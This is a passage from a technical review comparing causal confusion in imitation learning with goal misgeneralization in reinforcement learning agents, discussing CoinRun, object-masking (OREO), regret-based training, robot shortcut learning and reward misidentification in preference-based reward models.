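A policy that ignores the image has R = 0 and S = 0, and scores zero. In confounded Pong, the first kind of edit would change the number and the second would move the ball.

Liu and colleagues also tried noise and dropout as a control, which is the closest any of this work comes to testing whether random hiding reduces measured reliance. The score for visual evidence rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and the rate at which a nearby object diverted the arm fell from 68% to 60%, both within the margins of error. Adding distracting objects to the training images while keeping the correct action the same helped much more, bringing the score to 0.51 and the diversion rate to 36%. OREO might do better than the control because it hides whole objects, which the control did not. But adding distracting objects trained the policy to ignore them while they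 were visible, which OREO doesn't do.

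## How the result bears on goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using agents trained by rewarding their actions instead of having them imitate an expert. They say an agent trained on a reward R misgeneralizes if it earns little of R in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to be optimizing a different reward, R′.

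*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to any learning system. It also requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little extra training would enable it to do so. The agent doesn't need to represent a goal internally, as long as its behavior is consistent with one.

Park and colleagues don't discuss goal misgeneralization. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) make the link in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, where they argue that causal confusion can make agents fail outright or pursue the wrong goal. Their example is the game CoinRun.

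### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

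Two further tests help to show what the agent had learned. The researchers ran its critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, on 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the coin made no clear difference. The researchers also made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Its goal therefore looks more like "move right" than "reach the wall" or "reach the coin".

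Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomization reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could collect coins anywhere. When they made the coin invisible, the agent trained with a fixed coin scored almost the same as before, so it was probably getting most of its coins by accident.

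### How the two failures compare

In both causal confusion and goal misgeneralization, the training data fit more than one rule, and the learner learns one that later fails. In the original CoinRun levels, "go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. Similarly, "brake for pedestrians" and "brake when the brake light is on" both match nearly all of the recorded driving. Langosco and colleagues expect learners to favor the wrong rule when it uses simpler features or provides more frequent feedback.

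The two failures appear at different times. A car that relies on the brake light fails as soon as it drives itself, even on familiar roads, because its own actions control the light. The CoinRun agent acts for itself throughout training and does well until someone moves the coin. Letting a policy act and correcting its mistakes can therefore expose the brake-light problem, but not the coin problem unless the levels change.

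An agent's own actions can also trigger goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid world where shields protect it from monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed.

The failures also tend to look different. A causally confused policy often just plays badly, while a misgeneralizing agent is good at the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues make this distinction precise by comparing two explanations of a path τ through the environment:

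$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first treats the path as produced by an agent pursuing some reward R, and the second as the output of a "device", a fixed rule d for reacting to observations. The two η terms are prior probabilities. Low reward counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent explanation fits better on average. In a grid world, the probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old location and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random.

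CoinRun is a clear case of goal misgeneralization, but whether the brake-light car is one depends on how it drives. Erratic driving would only show a lack of skill. If the car follows its route skillfully but never brakes for anyone, its behavior fits the goal "get there without stopping", and Shah and colleagues' definition could include it.

Some robot policies show both causal confusion and goal misgeneralization. They learn by imitation to rely on a misleading cue, and they competently do the wrong task. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, told three policies trained on a large collection of robot demonstrations to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a coke instead, a task from a different part of the collection. In another test, the researchers trained a policy on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another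 filmed from viewpoint B. Given the second instruction from viewpoint A, the policy carried out the first.

### Would hiding objects help?

The case for using OREO against goal misgeneralization would go like this:

1. In both failures, the policy settles on one of several rules that fit the training data.
2. It settles on the wrong one because that rule uses a cue that is easy to learn.
3. Hiding objects at random makes each cue unreliable, so the policy has to learn to use the others as well.
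4. One of the others is the intended goal, so the policy will pursue that goal when it separates from the cue.

The first premise is true and the second is plausible. The third holds only for cues that are objects, and "move right" is not an object. The fourth is the weakest, because a policy can respond to every object on the screen without treating the intended one as its goal.

Suppose an expert who wants coins plays the original CoinRun levels, and a policy learns from the recordings with OREO. The coin and the end wall each have their own code, and "move right" is a good rule under every mask. A quarter of the masks hide only the coin, but the expert in those frames is still heading right, so the policy learns to run to the end with no coin in view. Another quarter hide only the wall, which teaches the policy to run right when it sees a coin.

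If the coin is instead on a ledge in the middle of the level, the OREO policy might respond to it more than an ordinary behavioral clone would, and collect it a little more often on the way. But its training hasn't favored stopping for the coin over running to the end.

Confounded Atari provides more useful data for OREO than the original CoinRun levels do. In Atari, the printed number differs from the correct action whenever the expert changes its action, so hiding the number can help the policy learn what to do at those moments. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the data doesn't show which of the two is the goal, and hiding objects can't add that information.

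OREO could even make goal misgeneralization worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that improving a planning agent's world model could have this effect if its reward model is wrong, since the agent would plan more competently toward the wrong goal. Similarly, OREO might produce a CoinRun agent that dies less often but still skips the coin.

Park and colleagues didn't test OREO on CoinRun, and none of the goal misgeneralization studies above involved hiding objects. A simple test would be to train policies with and without OREO on levels with the coin at the end, move the coin, and count how often each policy skips it. Repeating the test with an invisible coin would show how often the policies collect it by accident.

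### Information that separates the goal from the cue

The most direct remedy is to train in situations where the goal and the cue disagree, but such situations may be rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a few may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of training levels distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most α on average. Training that accepts any policy within ε of the best average score can therefore accept this agent if α is no larger than ε.

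Their solution is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short. The shortfall of policy π on level θ is its regret:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary looks for levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on those. If a mouse in a maze always runs to the corner where the cheese used to be, the adversary will pick mazes with the cheese somewhere else. When the policy can observe the level fully, any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is provably also within ε of the best expected score on any mix of the available levels.

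In two of the three grid worlds, agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of levels required different behavior for the right and wrong goals. In one of those two worlds, the cheese maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels were of this kind. The strongest method, which had access to the best possible score for each level, succeeded in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When it used estimated best scores instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex world. Regret-based training also needs access to levels that distinguish the goals and a correct reward in those levels, and a fixed set of demonstrations may provide neither.

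For robot demonstrations, Xing and colleagues measure how strongly an irrelevant factor v, such as the viewpoint, predicts a relevant one u, such as the instruction. If two datasets share no viewpoints or instructions, the normalized mutual information is

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where C is the total variety within the two datasets, measured as entropy in bits. With one viewpoint and one instruction in each dataset, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With two equally common values of each, C is 4 and the measure falls to 0.5. But the viewpoint still reveals which dataset a scene came from. The measure falls only because there is more to predict, so variety within each dataset doesn't remove the shortcut. Overlap between datasets, such as filming the same task from both viewpoints, does weaken it. Xing and colleagues recommend both, and found that carefully chosen changes to existing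 data also reduced shortcuts.

#### Changing the starting state

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) find nuisance variables by randomizing the expert's starting state. They compress each image into features, then check whether any variable in the starting state, such as a cart's position, is statistically related to both a given feature and the expert's next few actions. If no variable is related to both, they mask that feature permanently.

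In one test, the policy had to balance a pole on a cart while a colored square showed the previous action. At the first step, the square's color was unrelated to the randomized state, so the method masked it. Its policy did much better than behavioral cloning and nearly as well as one trained with the square covered by hand. On a robot-arm task, the method also beat cloning but did worse than masking by hand, probably because the features didn't cleanly isolate the nuisance variable.

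The researchers prove that, under their assumptions and with unlimited demonstrations, the method never masks a feature that influences the expert. The method requires control over the starting state, measurements of that state, and features that separate the causes of the expert's actions from nuisance variables. In CoinRun, randomizing the starting state would mean moving the coin, which would already provide the missing information.

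Pfrommer and colleagues also criticize an earlier method, whose description matches OREO, for weakening attention to a nuisance variable without eliminating it.

#### Searching for the right mask

Causal-ACT applies de Haan and colleagues' search to a modern robot policy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained a simulated two-armed robot to pass a red cube from one arm to the other, with six irrelevant cubes always in the same places. They then removed the extra cubes. ACT, the imitation method they started from, fell from 89% success to 23%. The other results without the extra cubes were:

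| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Causal-ACT, mask found by search | 82% |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | 48% |
| Causal-ACT, nothing masked | 2% |
| ACT, trained with varied extra cubes | 91% |

Every version of Causal-ACT was trained with random masks, so the gap between 48% and 82% is what the search added. OREO also plays with nothing masked, but its network doesn't take the mask as an input, so the 2% result may not apply to it.

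The search over masks helps only if policies that rely on the wrong cue score worse in its trial episodes. In CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, masks that kept only the coin could score as well as masks that kept only the wall. Varying the extra cubes worked better than the search, but it required new demonstrations and helped less when most of those demonstrations had many cubes.

### When the reward is learned too

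In CoinRun the reward was correct. Many systems instead learn a reward from people's preferences between pairs of behaviors, and this reward model can itself be causally confused. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 simulated preferences for each of three robot tasks, then trained policies on the learned rewards:

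| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These poor policies scored higher than the good ones under the learned rewards, so they had successfully optimized the wrong reward. Tien and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, in which the true reward is available throughout training.

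Removing irrelevant features greatly improved the reaching task but didn't help with feeding. The feeding model had learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. Nearly all the training examples approached the face from the front, where the two measures usually agree. The robot therefore moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head. Hiding objects would be a poor remedy, because the model needs information about both the spoon and the mouth and has learned the wrong relation between them.
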